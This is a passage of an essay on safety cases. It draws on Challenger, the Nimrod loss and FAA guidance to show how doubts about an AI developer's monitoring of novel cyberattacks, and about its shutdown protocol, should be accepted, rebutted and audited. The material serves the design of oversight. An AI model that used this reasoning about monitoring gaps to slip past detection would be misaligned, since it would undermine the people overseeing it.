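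The most serious category, "Significant", covers problems that could lead to a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure, or could affect compliance with operating rules. The manufacturer should resolve these before approval unless a mitigation or justification makes the effect on safety acceptable. For every open report, it should prepare a summary that affected companies can understand, available to the regulator on request. The summary describes the problem, the conditions in which it occurs and, for a significant problem, the reasons for tolerating it and any restrictions on operation.

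Under the guidance, a supplier can also count a mitigation that somebody else controls only after validating it with them. And if a problem could be "Significant" on some aircraft but one category lower on others, the supplier should choose "Significant". By the same standard for mitigations, an AI developer couldn't answer D1 by saying that its customers' security teams will catch whatever it misses, unless it had checked this with the customers.

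The FAA doesn't specify who carries out the formal review, though the company applying for approval is responsible for the overall process. It also sets no deadline for closing a report after approval. The guidance is voluntary, but a company that uses it should follow all the parts that apply unless the FAA accepts an alternative.

Marshall's written rule was strict too. Under a 1980 memo, an open problem with a critical component blocked a launch until engineers had established a way to prevent it from recurring, or had sufficient reason to conclude it wouldn't occur on that flight. In practice, Mulloy treated the constraint as a duty to discuss the problem before each flight and show that the latest damage was within past experience. The FAA's exception for justified problems could be treated similarly. An open record keeps the problem visible, but somebody still has to judge whether the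 reasons for tolerating it are good enough.

### When accepting a doubt is justified

In Assurance 2.0, a residual doubt is one that the developer can't eliminate or mitigate. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a spacecraft or other system designed to survive two faults. Experience may suggest that two is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault is always possible.

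They require a conscious, recorded decision to accept such a doubt, based on an assessment of its risk. Risk here means the likelihood that the doubt leads to a failure, multiplied by the harm that failure would do, ideally assuming the worst case. The developer compares this risk with a threshold and puts the doubt into a category.

| Category | Risk compared with the threshold | Can the doubt stay in a finished case? |
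| --- | --- | --- |
| Significant | One such doubt is above it | No |
| Minor | One is below it, but many together might be above it | Only if the developer keeps their number and total severity low enough, which makes them "manageable" |
| Negligible | Even many together are below it | Yes |

A developer who suspects that a step in the reasoning is wrong has to investigate that doubt and can't accept it as residual. For other doubts, it may be enough to know that the risk is well below the threshold, without an exact figure. Bloomfield and Rushby leave both the risk and the threshold to expert review for now, so a bad estimate could put a significant doubt in the wrong category.

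NASA's acceptance of the O-ring erosion failed these conditions. In February 1985, managers cut an 18-page analysis of the erosion to a single page for the most senior review. They left out the effect of cold weather, which the analysis had mentioned, and called the erosion an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy." "Redundancy" meant that the secondary O-ring would hold if the primary one failed. But as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident pointed out, NASA had classed the seal since December 1982 as a component without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

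The engineers also had a numerical argument. They calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a primary O-ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, which left a margin of about 5%. Then the inspection of June 1985 found 0.171 inches of erosion in the nozzle joint. Mulloy explained that the calculation assumed the primary ring had sealed, but the ring in this joint never had.

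If NASA had accepted the erosion on the written condition that it never exceeded 0.090 inches, the acceptance would have lapsed that day. Marshall responded by imposing the launch constraint, but only on the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, objected that if the analysis was wrong for one joint, engineers should have suspected the similar analysis for the other.

In Assurance 2.0, the one-day detection claim can count as true once the developer accepts D1, even though the developer has admitted that detection may take weeks. Telling an executive that the seven-day limit is established would therefore be misleading. The developer would do better to replace the limit with a claim it can defend, such as that the system could do little harm during those weeks.

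### How small doubts add up

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem using the example of software that checks code automatically and leaves some warnings for people to review. Each warning that a reviewer dismisses may point to a real bug. They write of such minor risks that "10 might be acceptable, but not 100."

Suppose a developer accepts several doubts, each with a 1% chance of being true, and any one of them would make the safety claim false. The chance that the claim is false then depends on how the doubts are related.

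| Doubts accepted | All true or all false together | Independent | Highest possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 30 | 1% | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 100% |

If the developer tolerates a 5% chance of being wrong, a doubt that carries a 1% chance looks harmless, but six independent doubts of that size together exceed the limit. A manager who approves them one at a time would see "1%" on each form and might never notice.

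The second column may understate the damage from doubts that come true together. If 30 doubts all depend on whether attackers can alter the monitoring logs, one successful method of altering them would make all 30 true at once. The developer should therefore group accepted doubts by cause as well as add them up.

A running total also protects against splitting a doubt into smaller ones. If a developer divided D1 into ten doubts about ten sorts of novel attack and called each of them minor, the sum would still be about as large as the original doubt. Clarissa/ASCE helps by reporting how many doubts a case has in each category, although the user chooses the categories.

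Ordinary uncertainty about evidence uses up the same allowance. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven inputs to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim. They expect that level to be very hard to reach where the inputs are forecasts. A total allowance of 5% leaves only about 0.7% for each input, and the calculation covers only a small fragment of a full safety case.

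These calculations may be too pessimistic. Bloomfield and Rushby think their methods probably underestimate confidence, and recommend using the numbers for comparison instead of taking them literally. Barrett and colleagues say that an argument with several independent lines of support for the same claim might earn higher confidence. Neither point makes it safe to accept doubts one by one without adding up their combined effect.

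### Accepting a doubt about the monitoring itself

Accepting D1 is harder than accepting a doubt about a third fault in a spacecraft. Engineers know roughly what a fault is and how often components fail, but nobody can describe the attacks that the monitoring in the seven-day argument is meant to catch. As Barrett and colleagues explain, a developer can't test whether a model can carry out a form of attack nobody has thought of, so the template by Goemans and colleagues proposes watching for such attacks after release.

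D1 is a doubt about that solution. To accept the doubt, the developer must estimate how likely an attack is to go undetected for more than a day and how much harm it would do. But if the developer knew enough about these attacks to estimate their harm, it could probably have tested for them. Barrett and colleagues suspect the same difficulty will arise for other AI risks wherever developers answer a doubt about unknown dangers by promising to monitor for them.

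They suggest adding a kind of residual doubt to Assurance 2.0 called "contextual doubt", which is doubt about outside conditions that the developer can't control. This would help people find and discuss such doubts, but it wouldn't supply the missing estimate.

Their more useful suggestion is to rely on resilience, which means limiting the harm whatever the attack turns out to be. For example, a developer could cap each customer's weekly use of the system, which would limit attacks that need heavy use, including ones nobody has imagined. The cap would do less against an attack that needs only one clever piece of code. The victims may also be hospitals or banks, and the developer doesn't control how quickly they can restore their systems.

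If past novel attacks stayed hidden for weeks, the developer can at least assume that a new one would take weeks to detect instead of a day. Past attacks are a weaker guide to the harm, because an AI system might help attackers do things their predecessors couldn't.

A developer that still can't say whether the risk is above or below its threshold hasn't met Bloomfield and Rushby's condition for accepting D1, so under their method D1 should stay active and the case should stay unfinished. This seems reasonable even though every new technology has some risks that nobody foresees, because D1 is more specific than a general worry about the unknown and concerns the argument's only safeguard against novel attacks. An executive could still choose to deploy, but she would know that the safety case was incomplete.

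### When the developer changes the plan

AI developers have good reasons to promise later work, since models change quickly and some evidence comes only from use. But these promises are often easy to make. Barrett and colleagues' checklist for cyber risk gives an example of a good response to unpredictable risks, which is to highlight the limits of the current evidence and "formalize an adaptive monitoring plan for unforeseen risks". A developer could do this in an afternoon and still have no monitoring in place at release.

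Anthropic's promise to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 is more specific. Each such model triggers the duty, and outsiders can see whether a report exists and criticise it, as METR did with Anthropic's report on automated research. But a report makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the findings, so a developer that uses a promised report to close a doubt should also say what it will do if the findings are bad.

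A company can usually revise its own safety policy, and it may have good reasons to. Suppose the developer closes D1 in March because of the test planned for June. In May, the outside specialists are unavailable, so the developer replaces the test with a discussion exercise in September. If D1 is marked as refuted, the top-level claim stays marked as true, even though the developer will never produce the promised evidence. Under Diemert and colleagues' pattern, the test would still be marked "UNA" and confidence would still be low. Somebody would then have to argue, wrongly, that a discussion exercise deserves as much confidence as 40 real attacks.

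Work is often delayed even when nobody deliberately changes the plan. Barrett and colleagues' checklist includes a check on whether the developer has allowed enough time to fill the remaining gaps, based on how long similar work has taken. In their example, a developer consults safety engineers at another company and doubles its estimate. The shuttle's engineers would have needed a bigger correction, because the review that headquarters wanted within two months took 16 months.

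### What an acceptable deferral needs

A developer can reasonably deploy before it has answered a doubt if the risk is tolerable in the meantime and the permission ends by itself. An entry for D1 might look like this:

| Condition | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | The head of security, who has the budget for the test and the authority to suspend access |
| Date | 30 June |
| Interim restriction | Only the 50 vetted customers have access, with a weekly limit on use |
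| Pass criterion | The monitoring team detects all 40 unannounced novel attacks within one day |
| Automatic reopening | D1 becomes active again on 1 July if the test hasn't passed, or earlier if a real attack goes unnoticed for more than a day or anyone changes the monitoring, the test or the restriction |

Until then, the doubt should be recorded as "accepted until 30 June", with the reasons the risk from 50 customers is tolerable. The developer needs those reasons in March, because the June test can't justify taking the risk in April.

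The interim restriction also gives the developer a reason to finish the test. Managers will want to know why the test is late if the developer can't sell to anyone else until the team passes it, whereas the developer would lose nothing by postponing it if all customers already had full access. Managers may also press for an easy test, so the developer should set the pass criterion before anyone sees a result. If the team catches 39 of the 40 attacks, it has failed, though the result may support a weaker claim about most novel attacks.

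When a doubt is reopened, the status of the case has to change even if nobody objects. Once D1 is active, the top-level claim becomes unsupported and the owner suspends access. She can propose a new date, but she should have to give new evidence that the risk is still tolerable, and somebody else should approve the extension. Otherwise the deadline could become like the shuttle's launch constraint, which the same manager imposed and then waived six times in a row.

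## What makes a rebuttal adequate

When the results of the June test arrive, somebody has to decide whether they answer D1. A perfect score shows that the monitoring team passed the test, but that may or may not be a good enough reason to close the doubt. Six questions help to decide:

1. Does the rebuttal answer the doubt as it stands in the record?
2. Could someone who holds the doubt accept the supporting facts first, and then reconsider?
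3. Would the evidence look different if the doubt were true?
4. Does the evidence come from the same version of the system, under the same conditions?
5. Does the author say what the rebuttal leaves out?
6. Does the author say what would reopen the doubt?

The 500 detections of known attacks don't answer D1 as recorded, because D1 is about novel attacks. "Our monitoring is fast enough" would persuade only people who no longer had the doubt. A rebuttal with either flaw fails whatever its other merits, so it makes sense to check for these flaws first.

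To answer a doubt as it stands, the developer also has to read it closely. In Barrett and colleagues' full wording, D1 is about past cyberattacks that people carried out without AI. The developer could therefore answer that those attackers left no trace with any AI company, whereas someone who uses the developer's system to prepare an attack leaves a record of every request. This doesn't refute D1, since the monitoring team still has to recognise an attack in those records, but it is a specific reason why past attacks might be a poor guide.

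Sometimes a developer has to ask a critic to clarify a challenge before answering it. Gohar and colleagues cite Rushby's argument that a challenge without a defined scope can't be shown to be false.

### Evidence that would look different if the doubt were true

The question about how the evidence would look has an exact form. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure that the mathematician I. J. Good developed with Alan Turing while they were breaking codes in the Second World War:

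Good's measure = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)]

Here C is the claim that the monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, and E is the evidence. Like the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, this compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. It gives zero for worthless evidence and a negative value for evidence against the claim.

The table compares a reassuring statement with a drill in which outside specialists plant 40 novel attacks and the team catches them all in time. The logarithms are to base 10.

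| Evidence | If the claim is false, the team... | P(E given C) | P(E given not-C) | Ratio | Good's measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Our team would recognise a novel attack" | misses some attacks | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.02 |
| All 40 caught | misses 20% of attacks | 100% | 0.013% | 7,500 | 3.88 |
| All 40 caught | misses 7% of attacks | 100% | 5.5% | 18 | 1.26 |
| All 40 caught | misses 1% of attacks | 100% | 67% | 1.5 | 0.17 |

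The figures for the statement are invented. They reflect that nearly every team says this about itself, including teams that miss attacks. The figures for the drill come from simple arithmetic, on the assumption that the planted attacks are a random sample of the novel attacks the team will face.

The drill is much better at ruling out poor monitoring than occasional misses. The specialists would need to plant about 290 attacks to rule out a 1% miss rate as firmly as 40 attacks rule out a 7% miss rate.

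One reason for using logarithms is that the values for independent pieces of evidence can be added. It would take about 54 independent statements like the one in the table to equal the drill against a 7% miss rate. Statements from 54 colleagues praising the same team would not be independent.

By Bayes' theorem, the ratio in Good's measure also tells people how far to change their minds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × ratio

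Barrett and colleagues use 75% as a hypothetical probability that D1 would hold up under investigation. Suppose the team misses 7% of novel attacks if D1 is true and none if it is false. Before any evidence comes in, the probability that the monitoring works is then 25% (odds of 1 to 3). The statement raises it to 26% (1.06 to 3), and the drill alone raises it to about 86% (18 to 3). That still leaves a 14% chance that D1 is true, which is too high to mark a serious doubt as refuted. If, more realistically, D1 being true means the team misses only 1% of novel attacks, the same perfect drill result raises the probability from 25% to only 33%.

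Evidence that seems to support a claim can even count against it. Good's example is the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. One contains 100 ravens, all black, and a million other birds. The other contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, where the claim is false, so Good's measure for the claim is about −1. Similarly, a developer might try to reassure reviewers by reporting that its team caught 30 novel attacks last month, but if that many attackers are active, some others have probably got through.

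Whether a rebuttal is adequate also depends on how its evidence was collected. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a wartime story in which the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the places without holes, because planes hit there hadn't come back to be counted. A developer's log of detection times similarly leaves out attacks that weren't detected, so its average could be five hours whether or not other attacks stayed hidden for weeks.

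Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. A second piece of evidence should also differ in kind from the first. After a drill in which every staged attack is spotted, another drill by the same specialists will probably go well too, even if their attacks are easier to spot than real ones. A search of old records by different investigators could find a problem that neither drill would reveal.

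### Versions, limits and reasons to reopen

Even good evidence may be about the wrong thing. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a test process is sound only if three claims hold: the test oracle is sound, the procedure is sound, and the tested software is the actual software. The third claim is worth writing down because AI developers change their products often. The monitoring also depends on detection rules, staffing and the list of people with access, any of which can change while the model stays the same. If the specialists ran the June drill on weekdays, it may be a poor guide to how the team performs on a public holiday, when an attacker might well choose to act.

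Authors should state the limits of their rebuttals because they usually know them best. Whoever organised the drill knows that the specialists never tried to steal a copy of the model, but someone who reads "40 of 40 detected" a year later doesn't know this and may use the result to support a claim it was never meant to cover.

An adequate rebuttal also says what evidence would reopen the doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby's template for an evaluator's final statement includes a heading for evidence that could disprove the safety case, and the same idea works for a single rebuttal. If a developer can't name any result that would reopen D1, their answer is probably too vague to be disproved, since a monitoring team is unlikely to have a proof.

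The trigger has to be an event that somebody could notice. "If the threat landscape changes" is useless because the threat landscape is always changing, so nobody could say when the condition had been met. "If a novel attack goes unnoticed for more than 24 hours" is much better, though it works only after somebody has discovered the attack.

### What Defeater Cards ask for

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers, some from neighbouring fields such as AI auditing, to design the Defeater Card, the form that described the drone with disagreeing sensors. Two of the researchers coded the material independently and then resolved their differences. The team combined the results with their own experience of building safety cases to produce 16 documentation criteria, numbered R1 to R16.

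| Criteria | What the team records | Use in judging a rebuttal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1–R5 | How the doubt arose, which version it concerned, who contributed and what they said | Helps to check that doubt and rebuttal concern the same version |
| R6 | Why the team raised, prioritised or dismissed the doubt | A reason for dismissal may be the rebuttal itself |
| R7–R10 | The doubt's premises, severity, operating conditions and affected component | Helps to check that the rebuttal fits the doubt |
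| R11–R14 | The limits of the mitigation, arrangements for re-evaluation, remaining risks, and how reliable the mitigation and its evidence are | Bears directly on whether the rebuttal is good enough |
| R15–R16 | The exchange of challenges and answers, and how the team reached its decision | Shows the history of the rebuttal |

Only R11 to R14 deal mainly with the quality of a rebuttal, and they specify what the team should report without setting a standard for it. A team could satisfy R14 by reporting that its evidence is unreliable. None of the 16 criteria covers whether the support is independent of the disputed claim, so a team could complete the card with a circular answer. R12 calls for re-evaluation triggers only when a defeater is "unresolved or evolving", but doubts that everyone considers settled need triggers more, because nobody is still monitoring them.

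Gohar and colleagues support seven criteria by citing 2021 guidance on assurance cases from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers. Five concern the record of the debate: where the doubt came from, an audit trail, the reasons for raising or dismissing it, the challenges and replies, and the history of decisions. The other two are the severity of the doubt and the limits of the mitigation. They also cite the guidance for the point that later reviewers lose much of what earlier ones learned if nobody keeps a record of the challenges and replies.

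Gohar and colleagues cite other works for re-evaluation triggers, remaining risks and the reliability of evidence. Those citations are only representative, so the guidance may cover these points too. But judging by what Gohar and colleagues take from it, the guidance is a better source on how to preserve an argument about a doubt than on how to tell when one side has won.

Gohar and colleagues tried the cards in two case studies and released 12 further examples. They report that reviewers could understand the cards people wrote using the form, but they leave user studies to future work. It is therefore unclear whether the cards make rebuttals better or only longer.

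### A card marked "Mitigated"

One of the two case studies concerns the claim that the DNA circuit reliably encodes the order in which other molecules arrive, within specified tolerances. The circuit's timing had drifted, but after the team adjusted its strands and concentrations, the timing came within 5% of predictions in a new test. Such molecular programs could, for example, deliver drugs to a target in the body.

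The card's status is "Mitigated", but it lists many limitations and remaining risks. The mitigation doesn't address changes in salt concentration (strictly, ionic strength) or the effects of long-term storage. The circuit is still sensitive to temperature and to the ageing of its ingredients, and timing errors may build up when several circuits run in sequence. Anyone using it outside the laboratory has to recalibrate it.

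The authors deserve credit for including all this on the card. The "Mitigated" status would be fair for a narrower claim about what the team tested, a single circuit with fresh ingredients under controlled conditions. But the claim in the safety case has no such restriction, so a reader who sees only "Mitigated" could easily think the circuit would keep time in a patient.

The team measured the timing by fluorescence, and the card's remaining risks include possible bias from the fluorescence readout. If the readout hid part of the drift, it could have done so in the new test as well. Measuring the timing by another method would help rule this out.

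The solution may also have side effects. According to the card, the argument assumes that shortening the binding sites makes the circuit more robust without changing how often it activates falsely. The new test results concern timing, so they don't settle this. The team should record false activation as a separate defeater, because even if the drift were completely fixed, the circuit could still activate when it shouldn't and so be unsafe.

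The card also doesn't specify what result would reopen the doubt. One possibility is any run under the tested conditions in which the timing differs from the prediction by more than 5%.

### Can a judgement be safe from new information?

Bloomfield and Rushby require the safety case as a whole to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. They also use this standard to decide when developers and evaluators can stop. It doesn't require certainty. A team that knows about a third possible fault in a spacecraft and deliberately accepts the risk can still meet the standard, because hearing about that fault again wouldn't change its judgement.

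Taken literally, the standard is impossible to meet. Bloomfield and Rushby say a case loses its indefeasibility "when there may be doubts that we do not know about", and there may always be such doubts. They acknowledge elsewhere that we cannot know whether a list of hazards is complete. Some doubts are especially hard to find because they concern assumptions the team does not realise it is making.

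The standard depends on what counts as a "credible" doubt, so people have to judge how hard the team looked for doubts and how settled the subject is. It is easier to be confident about a component engineers have studied for decades than about AI-assisted cyberattacks, where credible new information might appear next month.

One solution is to claim less. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from aircraft. A manufacturer may have about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had made over 150 million flights by 2019. No feasible test programme could justify confidence in that many flights. But the test flights may justify confidence in the first six months, when few of the aircraft are in service. If those months go well, they become evidence for the next six. An AI developer could similarly claim that one version of its system is safe for a limited group of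 customers until September. News about attacks in November wouldn't show that the claim was wrong.

A developer can name the news that would reopen a doubt and still be confident that no such news is coming, as indefeasibility requires, if the news is unlikely enough. For example, it can list "somebody finds a way to alter our records" because it would take such a report seriously, and still not expect one because capable people have tried to alter the records and failed. But if it thinks there is a 14% chance that the monitoring misses attacks, as in the example above, it can't be confident enough to meet the standard, and it needs to do more work or make a narrower claim.

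### An adequate closure of D1

A good closure of D1 might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Doubt | The evidence for one-day detection is unreliable, because past novel attacks stayed undetected for weeks. |
| Why the attacks stayed hidden | Outside investigators studied 25 of them. In 21, the attackers had deleted or altered the victim's logs. In the other four, the victim kept no useful logs. |
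| What is different now | Anyone who uses our system to prepare an attack leaves records on our servers. Specialists spent two weeks trying to alter those records and failed. |
| Test | Other specialists used the system in 40 unannounced attacks, with methods that the monitoring team hadn't seen. The team detected all 40, the slowest after 19 hours. A comparison with the 25 past attacks is attached. |
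| Version and conditions | The June version of the model and monitoring rules, hosted on our servers. The attacks included nights and weekends. |
| Limits | The test doesn't cover stolen copies of the model, or attackers who use the system so little that their requests look ordinary. It can't show that we detect every attack. |
| Disposition | Removed by changing the argument. The claim now reads: "Monitoring detects at least 90% of novel attacks prepared with the hosted system within one day, excluding attacks that make only slight use of it." |
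| What reopens it | An attack covered by the claim goes unnoticed for more than a day, somebody alters the records, or we change the model or the monitoring rules. |

The disposition isn't "refuted", because D1 was partly right. The old claim covered all novel attacks, and testing 40 couldn't have established that. The new claim fits the evidence much better. If the planted attacks were representative, a team that missed more than 10% of such attacks would have had less than a 1.5% chance of catching all 40.

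The weakest point is whether the planted attacks were representative. A critic who read the comparison could reasonably object that real attackers would have been more patient. That would be a useful disagreement about specific facts, and the developer could respond by planting slower attacks. If the developer had written only "our team is experienced", the critic would have had nothing to examine.

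Closing D1 this way also requires changes elsewhere in the argument. The seven-day claim can no longer cover every novel attack, so the developer has to change it and everything above it. The developer should also record the attacks that fall outside the new claim, including the share that the team may miss, as a new defeater against the top-level safety claim, and then address that doubt or accept it openly. If the developer narrowed one claim and left the rest of the argument unchanged, the weakness would only move to where fewer people would look for it.

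### When D1 should stay open

Suppose instead that the team catches 37 of the 40 attacks. In the three it misses, the specialists had divided the work among dozens of accounts, so no single account looked suspicious.

A miss rate of 3 in 40, or 7.5%, only weakly supports the 90% claim, because a team that misses 15% of attacks would do at least this well about 13% of the time. Worse, the three failures have a common cause, and any attacker who learns about it can use it repeatedly.

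The developer might also write a new detection rule for divided work, replay the same 40 attacks and report a perfect score. The team has already seen these attacks, so it would probably catch them all whether or not it could recognise a new method. Good's measure for the replay is therefore close to zero, even if the rule is sound. The developer needs 40 new attacks, preferably from people who know about the rule and are trying to get round it.

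Until then, D1 should stay active and the top-level claim unsupported. Barrett and colleagues suggest that if D1 holds up, the developer could also reduce the system's ability to cause novel attacks and then collect new evidence. This may work better than improving the monitoring, because the monitoring doesn't need to detect attacks that the system can't help with.

Some doubts are better answered by changing the arrangements than by any argument. Barrett and colleagues' defeater D2 is that decision-makers might ignore the shutdown protocol under pressure to keep the system online. Executives can promise to follow the protocol, but they would probably make that promise whether or not they would keep it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that an independent authority oversee shutdown decisions. The developer would still need to show that the authority is independent and can act within a day,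 but would no longer have to predict how its executives would behave with a lot of money at stake.

### Does this ever end?

The closure of D1 contains several new claims, so a sceptical engineer could question the clocks, the records, the investigators or the choice of attacks.

Most of these questions don't need an answer, because no plausible answer would change the decision. The slowest detection took 19 hours, so the clocks could have been wrong by almost five hours without affecting the result, and a possible error of ten minutes isn't worth investigating. The team does need to establish whether the planted attacks resembled real ones, because if they didn't, the doubt might have to be reopened. A team can stop when each remaining question is either too small to matter or one that nobody has a specific reason to raise.

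Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby let a team leave a refutation incomplete once it is satisfied that the doubt is wrong, because fully refuting a defeater can be "tedious". The team explains why and marks the defeater as addressed. This is sensible for a minor doubt but risky for D1, because everything then depends on the team's judgment being right.

The amount of work required is a stronger objection. A Defeater Card has about 24 fields, so a safety case with 200 defeaters would need about 4,800 entries, though software can fill in some of them. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that complete documentation takes a lot of time and that organisations will have to find their own balance.

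A team should put more effort into a rebuttal when an error would do more harm. Safety standards already do this for whole systems. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires both high-level and low-level requirements for software at its three most critical levels, but only high-level requirements at the level below. The same principle can apply to individual doubts. If a doubt could at worst cause a few hours of inconvenience, a sentence and a link to existing evidence may be enough. If it could cause serious damage, the team should answer all six questions in writing. If it could contribute to a catastrophe, the team should also run a new test that would probably fail if the doubt were true. The team may misjudge the harm, so it should be quick to reopen any doubt it closed with little effort.

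The six questions could also become another form to fill in. A bored author could write "none known" under limits and "if circumstances change" under reasons to reopen. It helps to require entries that could turn out to be wrong, such as a number, a date or a specific event. Somebody can check an entry like "The slowest detection took 19 hours". This won't stop a team from deliberately manipulating its record, which Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking", but it makes an empty answer easier to recognise.

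### Which doubts to answer first

Teams rarely have time to investigate every doubt at once. Barrett and colleagues propose an order. Doubts that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that could force wide changes to the argument or the system. The team then ranks the rest by a score:

priority = (probability + impact) / effort

Probability is the estimated chance that the doubt will hold up. Impact is how much confidence in the safety claim would rise if the team refuted the doubt, and effort is a relative estimate of the work involved. All three run from 0 to 1, and a team can give each of them a different weight. With equal weights and hypothetical figures, the scores for the two defeaters in the seven-day argument are:

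D1: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 ≈ 1.38

D2: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

So the team investigates D1 first. Taking effort into account makes sense because quick investigations may reveal a fatal flaw early, and a team with few people can deal with more doubts in the same time. Barrett and colleagues also intend the score to set the order of work, and still expect the team to resolve every defeater eventually.

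But dividing by effort strongly favours doubts that need little effort. A minor doubt with a 20% chance of holding up, an impact of 0.01 and an effort of 0.1 scores 2.1, well above D1, although it is less likely to be true and matters less to the argument. Impact hardly affects the ranking in Barrett and colleagues' example, because the impact figures are much smaller than the probabilities. They notice the difference in scale and recommend testing how sensitive the results are to the weights. Giving more weight to impact would help, but the formula would still have no term for how much harm would follow if the doubt were true.

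The order in which a team works on doubts matters most when there is a deadline. Suppose a team has 60 working days before release. The drill for D1 takes 45 days and ten minor doubts take two days each, for a total of 65 days. If the team starts with the minor doubts, it finishes them on day 20, and the remaining 40 days are too few for the drill. D1 is then the only open doubt as the release date approaches, and the team could complete the safety case by answering it with a sentence about its own experience. If the team starts with the drill, it has 15 days left, enough to deal with seven of the minor doubts. The other three are much easier to accept openly than D1, and a hasty answer to one of them would do less damage.

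Teams should therefore sort doubts by possible harm before calculating any score, and use the score only to choose between doubts of similar severity. They should also start the slow tests for the most serious doubts straight away. While outside specialists prepare 40 attacks, the monitoring team can answer many of the doubts that take little work to resolve.

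## Who should check that doubts were properly closed

A team can rank its doubts sensibly and still close the most serious one with a weak answer, and the people who should catch this may never read that answer. This happened with the Nimrod, the aircraft that everyone involved assumed was "safe anyway".

### Hazard H73

On 2 September 2006 a fire broke out aboard the Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan. The aircraft exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot duct in the lower fuselage, a fire hazard that the safety case had listed as H73.

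The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, three organisations dealt with the hazards. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, BAE's customer, carried out the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

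| Stage | What happened to the recorded hazards |
| --- | --- |
| BAE's assessment | BAE leaves 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation of "further work". H73 is in both groups. |
| Handover meetings, 2004 | BAE gives the impression that it has completed the task, and deliberately doesn't disclose how many hazards remain. |
| Sign-off | The project team signs off BAE's work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ signs it off without having read any of them. |
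| Third phase | The project team rates the outstanding hazards itself, and puts H73 down as "Tolerable". |

H73 counts towards both percentages, so the share of hazards with unfinished entries was at least 40% and somewhat below 70%.

BAE's entry for H73 was poor work, but "Open" was the right status. The weak closure came later, when the project team changed the status to "Tolerable" on what Haddon-Cave called a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis". The sign-off had already taken place, so even a diligent adviser who checked only BAE's reports wouldn't have seen the final answer to H73, and somebody needed to check it again after the third phase.

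In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, part of the same duct system ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

It isn't clear that anyone had the job of auditing the closures. QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Because QinetiQ was called the independent adviser, people at the meetings could easily have assumed it was doing the audit. Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that they signed off the supposedly complete safety case during a PowerPoint session.

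The companies responded cautiously to the review. *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) reports that QinetiQ said it would "seek to learn" from the review but wanted time to digest it. BAE said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". In its press release, BAE Systems (2009) expressed deep regret for the deaths and said it had already applied the lessons. *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (Ministry of Defence, 2009) records that the Defence Secretary apologised again on behalf of the ministry and the Royal Air Force.

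BAE had grounds to dispute the cause, because most of the wreckage disappeared and investigators could only rank the possible sources of the fuel. But Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited it. Uncertainty about the fuel's source also doesn't affect whether BAE should have told its customer that 40% of the hazards were open.

### Six possible checkers

A useful checker understands the doubt, can see the evidence, has no strong reason to prefer one answer, and can change the doubt's status, but nobody does well on all four.

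| Checker | Knowledge | Access | Incentive | Power to reopen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author of the rebuttal | Knows the evidence and its weak points | Complete | Wants to finish | Has it, but rarely wants to use it |
| Person who raised the doubt | Knows what the worry was | Often partial, and none after leaving the company | Wants a real answer, or wants to avoid trouble | Can usually object but not decide |
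| Internal challenger | Knows the company and the system | Wide, if managers cooperate | Depends on the same managers as the author | Whatever the managers allow |
| Independent assessor | Knows other companies' cases, and less about this system | Whatever the contract allows | Wants more work from the client | Can refuse to sign |
| Regulator | Knows the industry, and often little about one design | Can usually demand documents | Fears blame for an accident, and also for delay | Can withhold approval |
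| Language model | Has read widely, but can't inspect anything itself | Whatever somebody gives it | No career at stake, but somebody chose the model and its instructions | None, unless people grant it |

The table has no separate row for the Nimrod's operators, but they would have made good challengers. Haddon-Cave found that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped to draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. He quotes the head of Air Command, who said that air and ground crews know most about how the aircraft fly and have the greatest personal interest in their safety. A mechanic who had mopped up leaking fuel might have questioned the "Tolerable" rating straight away, but she couldn't have replaced an engineer, because she might not have known how hot the duct became.

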